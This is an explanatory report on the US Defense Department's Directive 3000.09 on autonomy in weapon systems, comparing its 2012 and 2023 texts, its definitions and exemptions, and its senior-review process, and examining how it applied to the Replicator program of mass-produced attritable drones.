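# DoD Directive 3000.09 and mass-produced autonomous weapons: the US policy on autonomy and its application to Replicator

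## What the directive is and what "human judgment" requires

DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the US Defense Department's policy on weapons that handle some or all of finding and attacking targets without a person steering them. The department, also called the Department of War since September 2025, first issued the policy in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The policy covers armed drones, guided munitions and crewed platforms with autonomous functions, but not cyber operations, mines or anything unarmed. It binds only the Defense Department. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted in a review of the reissued text that it does not apply to the CIA, which has actively participated in armed drone operations.

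The directive requires senior officials to approve certain weapons, one type at a time. This raises the question of what the policy requires for cheap weapons that the Pentagon buys by the thousand. Military planners call these weapons attritable, meaning cheap enough that commanders can accept losing them in use. Replicator, announced by the Pentagon in August 2023, was to field thousands of attritable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The policy may also change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, ordered an update within 90 days, so a claim about "the directive" is only useful if it specifies the 2012 text, the 2023 text or a later one.

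### From 2012 to 2023

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) on November 21 of that year. A working group in the department had first reviewed the military's past use of autonomy and the lessons from it, according to the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper the US delegation submitted to United Nations talks in Geneva. The delegation cited the Patriot air defense system, which had accidentally shot down friendly aircraft. Studies of such accidents found that operator error often caused them and that better training and closer adherence to procedure could prevent them.

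The directive defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The term covers more than malfunctions, and the United States explained that even an attack on an approved target could count if the two sides had agreed to a ceasefire after the approval. The 2012 text relied mostly on engineering and training to reduce the risk. It called for realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, doctrine and drills for each system, and controls that a trained operator can understand and use to switch the system off. The more independent weapons also needed approval from three senior officials.

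A change in May 2017 updated office titles and references but not the policy. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the full reissue, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on January 25. The department reissued the directive partly because it has to renew or cancel its directives within ten years. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* also cited changes in the department and in the world, and Hicks spoke of "dramatic advances in technology".

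The 2023 text kept the central design rule and the two-stage senior review, and made three main additions. First, weapons that use AI must now follow the department's 2020 AI ethical principles, which require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" includes the ability to shut down a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. Second, a new working group supports the senior reviewers and advises the armed services on whether a given weapon needs review. Its members come from the policy, acquisition, research, legal, testing and AI offices and the Joint Staff. Third, a one-page flow chart helps program offices determine whether a weapon needs review.

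Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office and led the revision, called it "not a major policy change" in Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role* (2023). He argued that the approval requirements had not changed, because the same level of official still made the decision and the working group only put the paperwork together. Kahn, writing from outside the department, came to much the same view in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (2023).

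The 2023 update largely kept the policy's structure but changed some of its wording. In the 2012 text, testing and training "will ensure" that weapons work as anticipated; in the 2023 text, they "provide sufficient confidence" of it, which is a lower bar. Another rule became stricter. The 2012 text required a weapon to finish its attack within the time its commander intended, and the 2023 text extends this requirement to the area in which the weapon may attack. Under the 2023 text, minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission, rather than eliminating all risk.

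### Autonomous, operator-supervised and semi-autonomous weapons

The directive sorts weapons by what the operator decides. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the sophistication of the technology matters much less.

Under the 2023 directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can "select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator. Such weapons are not new and do not require modern AI. Gregory Allen's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (CSIS, 2022) gives the example of the Harpy, a decades-old Israeli drone. The Harpy circles over a region for up to nine hours, and when it detects radio emissions that match its stored library of enemy radars, it flies at the source and destroys it. Whether a weapon steers or navigates autonomously does not affect whether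 it meets the definition.

An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system picks its own targets, but its design lets the operator step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

A semi-autonomous weapon system attacks only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. It may automatically track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected targets, time the shot and home in on the target. "Fire and forget" missiles count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely that the seeker, when it switches on, will find only the chosen target in its field of view. A specific target group must be a particular set of things, such as one formation of enemy tanks, rather than any tank of a given model.

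People outside the Pentagon usually call these three categories human "out of the loop", "on the loop" and "in the loop". In practice, the boundaries between them can be unclear. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that a person selected.

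A second difficulty is that one machine can meet the definitions of both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous weapon. An autonomous weapon is one that *can* select targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon is one *intended* to attack only what an operator selected. The Altius drones made by the company Anduril can reportedly run a whole mission without help, but an operator makes the final call on each attack, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive cited by Just Security. The category then depends on operating rules and on software settings that someone could change.

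The 2012 text explicitly required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to make sure that a weapon that lost its radio link would not select and attack new targets by itself. The 2023 text omits this instruction. Its definition of "semi-autonomous" arguably leads to the same result, since a weapon built to choose new targets when jammed is not intended to attack only targets selected by an operator. The omission still matters because the Congressional Research Service expects militaries to want autonomous weapons in large part for operating where communications fail.

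### Two common misreadings

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, although many people, including some senior officers, have believed that it does.

Allen's CSIS article gives examples of officers who, in his view, misstated the policy. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements at the Pentagon's joint office for countering drones, said that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". Two months later General Mike Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, said he thought it well within current policy that for lethal force against a person "you have to have a human in that decision-making process". Allen replies that neither the directive nor any other department policy contains such a requirement, and that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the directive. Some of the counter-drone uses that Pelini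 thought were forbidden did not even need senior review.

The directive sets out a review procedure, but both campaigners and some Pentagon leaders mistook it for a prohibition. Kahn recalls that Human Rights Watch called the 2012 text "the world's first moratorium" on fully autonomous lethal weapons, apparently because it had an expiry date, as every Defense Department directive does. Inside the Pentagon, she writes, some leaders treated the extra review as a barrier to developing autonomous systems at all.

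US officials have consistently said that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons. Meier (2016) said in *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, the US opening statement at that year's Geneva talks, that it "neither encourages nor prohibits" future autonomous weapons. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that it did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system. Still, the policy can deter development if people mistake it for a ban. Allen wrote in 2022 that no part of the department had tried to get a weapon through the senior review, and he took this as proof of how demanding the review was. He may be right, but the lack of attempts could equally come from the confusion he describes, or from program offices keeping their weapons inside the categories that need no review.

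### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" asks for

The central rule in both texts requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 glossary defines neither "appropriate" nor "judgment".

The Congressional Research Service reads the rule as requiring human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which is broader than manual control. According to its *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a person assesses the operational environment and decides to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. The service cannot bind the Pentagon, but its reading fits the government's own. In 2018, the United States told the Geneva talks that the rule reflects "a deliberate decision" to permit weapons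 programmed to make targeting "decisions".

In a hypothetical example in the US paper, a commander wants to attack an enemy headquarters complex. The commander establishes that the complex is a lawful military objective, and software confines the weapon to the complex. The weapon may choose what to strike there, which the delegation compared to firing artillery at an area of land that is itself a lawful target. A person makes the legal assessment before launch, and the machine makes none.

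Other rules in the 2023 text partly clarify what the phrase requires. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off the attack or get further input from an operator. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. The services must certify that operators have had the training to exercise judgment, and whoever authorizes or directs the weapon's use must do so with care and within the law of war. These rules apply whether or not the weapon goes to senior review.

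Many critics want a different standard, "meaningful human control". Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Filling the Empty Box* credits the British organization Article 36 with putting the phrase at the center of the debate. Human Rights Watch (2018) called it the strongest available wording and wanted it to govern the selection and engagement of targets. The Congressional Research Service reads the directive as allowing a weapon to take that step alone. In its 2023 review, Human Rights Watch argued that "control" is the better word because it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to stop a weapon from acting wrongly.

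American officials have two replies. Meier said that "meaningful human control" is subjective and hard to understand, and that the relationship between people and machines extends through a weapon's whole development and use, not just the moment of attack. The United States added in 2018 that a person can have control without exercising judgment, or the reverse. An operator who reflexively presses a button to approve each strike the system recommends controls the weapon but exercises almost no judgment. An Air Force system that takes control of the aircraft from the pilot just before it would hit the ground still does what the pilot wants.

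The button example is good evidence against the view that a human in the loop is enough, but weaker evidence that judgment without control is enough. A commander may think hard before launching a weapon and then learn ten minutes later that civilians have moved into the area. If nobody can recall the weapon, the earlier judgment is of little help. The limits on time and area make this less likely, but the 2023 text does not require every autonomous weapon to have an operator who can call it off in flight.

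The word "appropriate" is also vague. Human Rights Watch objects that neither the 2012 nor the 2023 text makes clear what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the UN talks, similarly complained that it could not tell how much judgment the United States thought an individual attack needed to be permissible. On this view the word constrains very little, because an official who favors a weapon can call nearly any arrangement appropriate. The question of who decides is partly settled, since three named officials must verify that each weapon reaching senior review allows appropriate judgment, but the standard they should apply remains open.

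The United States defended the word "appropriate" by arguing that no single level of human judgment would make sense, because the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare, settings and even functions within one weapon. Its main example was defense against incoming missiles, where systems such as the ship-mounted Phalanx gun react faster and more accurately than a human gunner could. Requiring a person to approve each shot would make them useless. The US delegation also thought that detailed standards would soon go out of date.

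The Phalanx case is a convincing argument against setting one fixed level of human judgment for all weapons. It is a weaker argument against publishing any levels, since the department could set out what it expects for particular classes of weapon. It already treats some missile defenses separately when deciding what needs senior approval. The critics' phrase would not settle the matter by itself either, because "meaningful" is about as open to interpretation as "appropriate", as Just Security observes. The underlying disagreement is over whether a person must decide on each target or may decide once, before launch, for all the targets the weapon will find.

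When weapons are cheap and numerous, that one decision can cover many attacks. Anduril already advertises "teams of low-cost autonomous systems under the command of a single human operator". The 2023 text sets no ratio of operators to weapons and no limit on how many attacks may follow from one decision to launch. On the official reading, an officer who releases two hundred drones into a bounded area for an hour could meet the judgment requirement as fully as one who fires a single missile.

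## Which weapons need senior approval and what the reviewers check

Whether senior officials review a drone like those two hundred depends on who picks its targets and what the weapon is for, not on its price or quantity. Under the 2023 version of the Department of Defense's directive, a covered system needs approval from three senior officials unless one of four exemptions applies. They must approve it before formal development and again before fielding.

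### Scope and the four exemptions

The directive does not cover cyber operations, mines, anything unarmed, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions, or munitions that an operator steers by hand, such as laser- or wire-guided ones. A scout drone that finds enemy vehicles by itself is therefore outside the policy unless it carries a warhead. Human Rights Watch recalls a complaint that early armed drones escaped proper review because the military first deployed them unarmed, for surveillance. The 2023 text partly addresses this complaint because, as Kahn points out, an existing weapon that gains autonomous functions now needs review even if the original has been in service for years.

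A weapon covered by the policy does not need senior review if its intended use fits one of the exemptions in paragraph 1.2.d. The broadest exemption is for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what an operator has selected. To qualify for this exemption, a weapon must have no mode in which it is meant to work autonomously, not even one that crews rarely use.

Another exemption covers operator-supervised weapons used for local defense of installations and crewed platforms against "time-critical or saturation" attacks, which are too fast or too large for people to handle target by target. The standard example is the Phalanx gun. The Navy has deployed it since 1980, according to Horowitz's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). An operator normally controls the gun directly and switches it to automatic when more threats arrive than a person can track. Horowitz says such systems are exempt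 because the department's ordinary reviews already keep them safe.

These defensive weapons may select only "materiel" targets, the military's term for equipment. They may not select people as targets, but the equipment they attack may have people inside. Scharre's (2023) clause-by-clause commentary, *NOTEWORTHY*, lists aircraft and vehicles among the permitted targets, and both usually have crews.

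The 2023 text added an exemption for operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again against materiel. Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, noticed that this clause does not limit the defense to local, time-critical or saturation attacks. A supervised gun on a drone boat could therefore fire at approaching craft without senior approval, even if an operator had plenty of time to choose the target. The main remaining limit is that the weapon must be "defending" the vehicle or vessel, a term the text does not define.

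The last exemption covers weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel. The 2012 text gave "some forms of electronic attack" as an example, which would include jamming a radar. These weapons need no supervising operator.

An exempt weapon must still meet the design rule on human judgment, pass realistic tests and go through a legal review. The 2023 text requires the department's acquisition office to make programs document why a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre compares this to a box that programs must check, and writes that the acquisition process previously had no such box. The text does not name the official who decides that a weapon is exempt. The working group on autonomous weapons advises on this only when a service or agency asks. Human Rights Watch has called for clarity about who is responsible.

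### The two approvals

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sign both approvals, one before formal development and one before fielding. The under secretary for research and engineering also signs the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment also signs the second. If they refuse, the directive's flow chart ends at "Do not develop or field the system." The deputy secretary can waive the process in cases of urgent military need.

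In a major program, formal development begins at a point in the acquisition process called Milestone B. In other programs, it begins after the preliminary design review that ends the phase for maturing the technology. The directive as a whole covers design and testing, so Horowitz's conclusion that nothing in it regulates research, prototyping or experiments is right only about the senior review. A prototype does need the second approval once the military makes it available for operational use, because the definition of "fielding" expressly includes prototyping efforts.

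The officials verify different things at each stage:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate judgment in the planned use | Controls, doctrine and training have shown that they allow it |
| Time and area | The weapon is designed to finish attacks within the intended limits, or else to stop or ask an operator | No separate check |
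| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use account for it | No separate check |
| Safety and security | The design minimizes failures and their consequences | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance and shown that the system can be reprogrammed quickly |
| Training and controls | No separate check | Operators can learn the system's limits and switch its functions on and off |
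| AI ethical principles | Plans exist to follow them | Use of the AI will follow them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

The 2012 text had 11 requirements across the two stages, and the 2023 text has 14. The three new ones are the check on non-targets and, at both stages, consistency with the AI principles. Scharre calls the non-target check an important addition, because much of the concern about autonomous weapons is that they will attack the wrong thing. However, officials make this check when they have a design and a plan, before the weapon is finished. At the second approval, they have to rely on the test results and the legal review to identify the same danger.

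The reprogramming requirement is also new. Developers must show that they can change the system fast enough to correct unintended behavior that appears in operations, but the text does not specify a time limit.

Opinions differ on how hard the review is to pass. Horowitz describes it as a simple checklist, based on existing rules, that any weapon should be able to meet. Gregory Allen, writing for CSIS about the 2012 version, called it "incredibly rigorous" because each requirement takes considerable evidence and some of the department's most senior people must sign off. Both can be right, since showing that a weapon meets a familiar requirement may still take a lot of work. The difficulty also depends heavily on how much risk the officials accept, which the 2023 text does not quantify. It makes the research under secretary responsible for overseeing the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk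 and reliability", which Scharre expects will help settle how safe a weapon has to be.

An approval covers a type of weapon, and the directive does not limit how many the military may then buy. A modified version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ enough to fall outside the original approval.

### One loitering munition, four uses

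A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area and then dives on a target. Suppose a unit has one with a camera and software that recognizes tanks.

If the operator watches the video, picks one tank and orders the strike, the munition is semi-autonomous and exempt from senior approval. It remains exempt even if the radio link drops during the dive, because a semi-autonomous weapon may home in on its own on a target that a person chose. Just Security describes a similar real operation, Ukraine's Spiderweb attack on Russian airfields in June 2025. Operators selected the final targets on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the signal.

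If the operator picks one formation of tanks on a road and lets the munition choose which tank to hit, the weapon is still semi-autonomous, because the formation is a "specific target group" that a person selected.

Next, the operator marks an area on a map and orders the munition to attack any T-72 tank it finds there. The operator hasn't selected a particular tank or formation, and a tank model does not count as a specific target group, so the munition is now an autonomous weapon. Searching for tanks to attack fits none of the exemptions, so the weapon needs senior review. The Israeli Harpy searches for enemy radars in the same way.

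Finally, the designers add an abort button. If the operator can use it in time to prevent unacceptable damage, the munition becomes an operator-supervised weapon. It still needs senior review, because the exemption for supervised weapons covers only those used for defense.

A different mission could change the result again, even with the same aircraft, software and abort button. Suppose the munition circles over a convoy of robotic vehicles and attacks any T-72 that approaches. It is now a supervised weapon defending uncrewed vehicles against materiel, so it appears to be exempt under the wording of the 2023 text. A reviewer might object that a munition sent well ahead of the convoy is attacking rather than defending, but the clause does not limit how far away the threat can be.

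Because the category depends on intended use, the directive also covers units that change the use later. Adding a search mode to the one-tank munition, for example, turns it into an autonomous weapon that needs its own review. Combatant commanders, who run US operations in the field, must make sure that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon outside the exemptions without approval. Enforcing these rules requires knowing what the weapon did in flight, which can be hard to establish. Just Security recounts the dispute over the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that a 2021 UN report linked to possible autonomous attacks in Libya. The manufacturer says a human operator performs its strikes, while some analysts concluded from its use without a data link that it had acted autonomously.

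Horowitz imagines a future air-to-air missile that a pilot fires where communications do not work. The missile turns on its seeker, uses computer vision to look for a target and cannot be recalled. He compares it to today's radar-guided missiles, but with a smarter seeker. For the purposes of senior review, the two are alike only if the crew has picked the target and follows procedures that make it likely the seeker will detect only that target. If the crew fires the missile to find any enemy bomber in the area, it is an autonomous weapon and needs senior approval.

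### The 2012 and 2023 texts compared

The 2023 revision changed the approval process less than it changed the exemptions. The table compares the Department of Defense's 2012 wording with the 2023 text.

| Clause | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | No exemption | Exempt if an operator supervises and the targets are materiel |
| Defense of installations and crewed platforms | Exempt for static defense of crewed installations and onboard defense of crewed platforms | Also exempt when a networked weapon defends them from elsewhere |
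| Person in charge of the weapon | "Human operator" | "Operator" |
| Specific target group | No definition | A discrete group, such as one tank formation |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not select and attack new targets | No such rule |
| Military signatory | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Vice chairman |

The two wider defensive exemptions matter most. Scharre explains that the Pentagon can now put a supervised system such as Aegis, the Navy's shipboard combat system, on an uncrewed vessel without special approval. The old exemption also kept people next to the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Under the new one, the operator may be far away and depend on a network that an enemy will try to jam. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed to let an operator intervene, which leaves unclear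 whether a weapon still counts as supervised while the link is down.

Removing "human" before "operator" had much less effect, because both the 2012 and 2023 glossaries define an operator as a person. Scharre saw no need to worry about machines controlling other machines.

Scharre considers the new definition of "specific target group" the most significant clarification in the document. The term had caused considerable confusion, and it determines how much freedom a semi-autonomous weapon can have. In the loitering-munition example, the definition distinguishes striking one formation from searching for any T-72.

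The removal of the 2012 rule on lost communications matters mainly for accidents, since a drone built to hunt for new targets when jammed would still need senior review. The 2012 rule applied regardless of why the drone picked a new target, but the exemption in the 2023 text depends only on the weapon's intended modes. If a software fault makes a jammed drone choose a new target, the general duty to reduce failures to acceptable levels now covers it.

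The limits on time and area are now a further constraint. Scharre correctly reads them as barring the department from fielding autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. But the bounds are whatever the commander intends, and the directive sets no maximum time or area.

Human Rights Watch raised a different concern, about the definition of "unintended engagement". The 2012 text defined it as force "resulting in damage to" unintended people or objects, which the 2023 text changed to force "against" them. The organization feared that the policy would no longer cover a weapon that hit its target but also wrecked civilian infrastructure nearby. A Pentagon official replied that the change was meant to broaden the term. The concern is partly justified, because the new wording no longer clearly covers incidental damage that the commander was prepared to accept. The most serious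 cases remain covered, since both definitions include unacceptable collateral damage.

Human Rights Watch also objected that the 2023 revision deleted several references to "control", including the 2012 warning about "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The revision still covers hijacking, because it requires protection against unauthorized parties "interfering with the operation of the system".

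### The 2026 arguments over definitions

The directive's categories apply to weapons, but software now does much of the work of finding targets before anyone launches a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, which Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande published in June 2026, argues that the directive should treat this software as a weapon system in its own right. The existing definition depends on whether a system can select and engage targets without an operator, and they argue that it should not matter whether the system is a munition or a program that commands munitions. They propose defining an autonomous weapon system as any "agent" of either kind that can select and engage targets without an operator once activated.

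The CSIS paper's main evidence comes from Ukraine, which uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month and coordinates them through battle-management software called Delta. According to the paper, drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war. These figures show how important the software has become, but not that it already chooses and attacks targets alone. The paper describes a typical drone strike as the work of three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack, and describes autonomous decisions by the software as a future development.

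The 2023 text may already cover such a system. An operator has to be a person, so if software chooses the drone's target, no operator has selected it. The drone and the software together would then be an autonomous weapon. But the directive excludes systems that are not weapons, and a program office could describe the software as a planning tool and the drone as a munition that executes commands. The CSIS definition would rule out that argument, but it is unclear how much else it would cover. The paper also suggests covering any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", which could include a program that only sorts sensor data for a human analyst.

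Noah Tan, writing in Just Security in July 2026, would keep the current definitions and make them more precise. Tan wants the Pentagon to explain how tightly bounded a specific target group must be, and where AI agents that propose plans of attack to commanders fit within the definitions. Tan also agrees with CSIS that future weapons may be part of a larger network and that definitions centered on the single weapon will become harder to apply. Tan's clarifications would be more useful to a team that builds one loitering munition, since its hardest question is how far a tank formation can scatter and still be the group the operator chose. The CSIS proposal matters more when a single program assigns targets to hundreds of drones.

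## How the directive applied to Replicator

Replicator bought both individual loitering munitions and software for coordinating large groups of drones, so it tested whether the directive's categories fit both. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced the initiative on August 28, 2023, seven months after she had approved the 2023 version of the directive. Greenwalt (2023), in *DOD's Replicator Program*, quoted the goal to a House subcommittee: to "field attritable autonomous systems at scale of multiple thousands, in multiple domains" within 18 to 24 months. Replicator was meant to offset China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and troops.

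Replicator created no new office and mostly sped up systems that the armed services already had under way, according to *Move Fast and Scale*, an insiders' history (Hicks and Sherman, 2026). Because Replicator was not itself a weapon program, the directive applied to each weapon separately, and the services remained responsible for submitting any that needed senior review.

Some of the people running Replicator would also have a role in reviewing its weapons. Hicks oversaw it with Admiral Christopher Grady, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who must sign both senior approvals. Hicks could waive the review. Michael Horowitz, who had led the 2023 revision of the directive, advised her team before the launch on what was technically feasible. This overlap probably helped programs get quick answers about the policy, but it also meant that an official responsible for meeting the deadline would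 help decide whether a weapon was ready.

### What officials promised

According to ExecutiveGov's *Kathleen Hicks*, a trade-press summary of the launch speech, Hicks said that the department would develop the systems in line with its ethical and responsible approach to AI. The Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023), an official news story about her second speech, on September 6, quotes her on delivering "safe and reliable, combat-credible capabilities at speed and scale" and does not mention the directive. She also said that "all-domain attritable autonomy", the initiative's term for its cheap systems, was "not synonymous" with weapons because such systems had many uses "beyond delivering weapons effects".

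Her later remarks were similarly general. In October 2024 she said that the Pentagon had worked to lead the world in "responsible policies for military use of autonomous systems and AI", according to the Department of Defense's *Hicks Highlights DOD's Commitment to Responsible AI Use*. In another Department of Defense news story, she lists updated policies on autonomous weapons among the department's achievements, presumably referring to the 2023 directive.

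In these statements she gave assurances of responsible use but did not promise that particular weapons would go through senior review. The omission had little legal importance because the directive bound the department regardless of what she said in a speech. It mattered more to outsiders, who could not tell from her words whether Replicator included any weapon that would choose its own targets.

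The most specific public account came in February 2024 from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology and coordinated Replicator. In DefenseScoop's *DIU consults Pentagon policy shop to move Replicator technology at ‘responsible speed’*, Aditi Kumar, a deputy director of the unit, said it worked closely with the Pentagon's policy office. She correctly described the policy as requiring human judgment rather than a human in the loop. Her team was choosing systems while Indo-Pacific Command, which would use them, was still refining its plans for fighting with them, and those plans might assume a level of autonomy that nobody had built yet. "If DOD Directive 3000.09 kicks in and applies," she said, the unit would bring in the policy office and speed up the review.

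Kumar's "if" suggests that the Pentagon selected some systems before their category was settled. This is unsurprising, since the category depends on the intended use, which was still changing. Consulting the policy office early was sensible. But in the review before formal development, officials are supposed to verify a design against "envisioned planning and employment processes", and they can't do that well until someone has settled those processes.

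In a letter dated March 26, 2024, Public Citizen (2024) and 13 other civil-society groups urged Hicks and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin to clarify that Replicator would not involve autonomous weapons. "This is no place for strategic ambiguity," they wrote. They argued that such weapons would face battlefield conditions they weren't programmed for, and that swarms carried extra risk because the behavior of networked systems is hard to predict. They also feared an arms race.

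The groups were asking for more than the directive requires, since it permits autonomous weapons that pass review. Officials could have replied usefully without accepting a ban, for instance by saying how many of the selected systems had an autonomous mode. When the department announced more systems eight months later, it did not say whether any met the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon.

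### The systems and their categories

Hicks approved a first group of systems in December 2023 and a second in the summer of 2024. The Department of Defense named only some of the systems, to keep details from the Chinese military. *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Announces Additional Replicator All-Domain Attritable Autonomous* (2024), a November press release from the department, covers the second group and names the Switchblade-600 from the first. It does not give a category under the directive for any system, so the right-hand column below is inferred from each system's described role.

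| System | Described role | What the 2023 text would imply |
|---|---|---|
| Switchblade-600 (AeroVironment) | Loitering munition | Exempt from senior review if an operator picks every target and it has no autonomous mode |
| Altius-600 (Anduril) | Loitering munition for the Marine Corps | Same test as for the Switchblade |
| Ghost-X (Anduril) and C-100 (Performance Drone Works) | Army drones for scouting and finding targets | Outside the directive while unarmed |
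| Enterprise Test Vehicle (four competing vendors) | Air Force prototype for trying out new components and weapon options | Depends on what it carries and who picks the targets |
| Low-cost long-range strike systems | Classified | Unknown |
| Uncrewed maritime systems | Classified | Unknown, including whether they are armed |
| Teaming software | Coordinating "hundreds or thousands" of uncrewed systems | Unclear: a planning tool, or part of an autonomous weapon |

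The Army drones could quickly come within the directive's scope. Soldiers can swap the drones' modular payloads, so a unit that fitted one with a warhead would have a weapon. Even without a warhead, a scout drone can supply the target for a munition that another drone carries.

The teaming software is harder to classify. The department wants it to help drones work together and keep operating when an enemy jams their communications. If an operator has already assigned a target to each munition, the software can reroute the group around a lost drone and the munitions remain semi-autonomous. If the software matches munitions to whatever targets the scout drones find while communications are down, the drones form an autonomous weapon, which would need senior review if it were offensive.

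### Deliveries and successors

In the Department of Defense's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Media Round Table* in November 2023, Hicks defined success as fielding thousands of attritable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. That put the final deadline in August 2025. The first systems reached troops in May 2024, and in January 2025 Hicks said the initiative was on track.

Publicly reported deliveries fell well short of the goal. T.S. Allen, a former director of Replicator's first phase, spoke at *Replicator and Beyond*, a Brookings Institution panel held in August 2025. Hicks and Sherman cite remarks from the event that "hundreds" of systems had arrived by June 2025, with "thousands more" on contract. Manufacturers would have had to deliver well over a thousand more in about two months to reach the goal, so the department probably missed it. Hicks and Sherman write that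 they cannot be sure because they left the Pentagon in January. They note that high winds and wildfires in California had disrupted production at AeroVironment, and that Congress passed the 2024 defense budget six months late.

A second phase, Replicator 2, began in September 2024 to protect bases and troop concentrations from small drones. Some of its weapons may fall under the directive's exemption for supervised local defense. The initiative later continued under other names. In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Replicator 2's work to a new joint task force, and by September the first phase had passed to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, part of Special Operations Command.

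Larger reorganizations followed in 2026. In July, Hegseth ordered the creation of a manager for all uncrewed systems who would report directly to senior leadership, Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management*. On September 30 he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Peniston (2026) described in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* as the military's 12th combatant command. Each armed service would also set up a component of the command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

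A November 30 memo set October 1, 2027 as the deadline for the command to begin initial operations. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new combatant command needs authorization from Congress, and that the planners also want "service-like authorities", including powers over acquisition. According to the memo, Hegseth is expected to delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

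Under the 2023 directive, the services design and test weapons and submit them for review, and combatant commanders must use them only as approved. Special Operations Command is the only combatant command also listed among the developers. If the new command buys its own weapons, it will need to be given the same duty to submit them for review.

### Ready-made products and prototypes

Replicator relied heavily on commercial companies. Three-quarters of the more than 30 firms with contracts were not traditional defense suppliers. The Department of Defense requires both senior approvals for a weapon that it "developed and then fielded". If a company has already developed a munition with its own money, the department may have no development phase to approve, and the weapon may go through only the review before fielding.

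This would skip the specific checks on risks to non-targets and on limits of time and area, which are part of only the first approval. The weapon would also lack the signature of the under secretary for research and engineering, who oversees reliability standards. The tests and legal review before fielding could still catch the same problems.

It is also hard to decide when fielding begins. Prototypes in operational use count as fielding, but tests, exercises and experiments do not. Replicator deliberately blurred this distinction. The department described the Altius-600 effort as "fielding and expanded experimentation", and planned to move selected Enterprise Test Vehicle prototypes straight into large-scale production.

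Suppose a Marine unit in the western Pacific has 50 munitions for an experiment when a crisis breaks out. The munitions do not need the second approval for the experiment, but unless they are exempt, they need it before a commander makes them available for real missions, which could be only hours later. Programs that expect this would do better to seek approval before the experiment ends.

### Software updates

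Hicks told reporters in November 2023 that in cheap autonomous systems the vehicle is "largely a bus" that carries the actual technology. Software improves much faster than vehicles do, which she saw as an advantage. For the reviewers, it means that the software, the most important part of the weapon, also changes most often.

A software update that adds a search mode to a semi-autonomous drone triggers senior review unless another exemption applies, even if the airframe is unchanged. The threshold is higher for a weapon already approved as autonomous, because the new version must "substantially differ" from the approved one to require another review. The directive gives no measure of "substantially". A patch that improves tank recognition by a few percent would presumably not need a new review, but one that adds trucks to the target list might.

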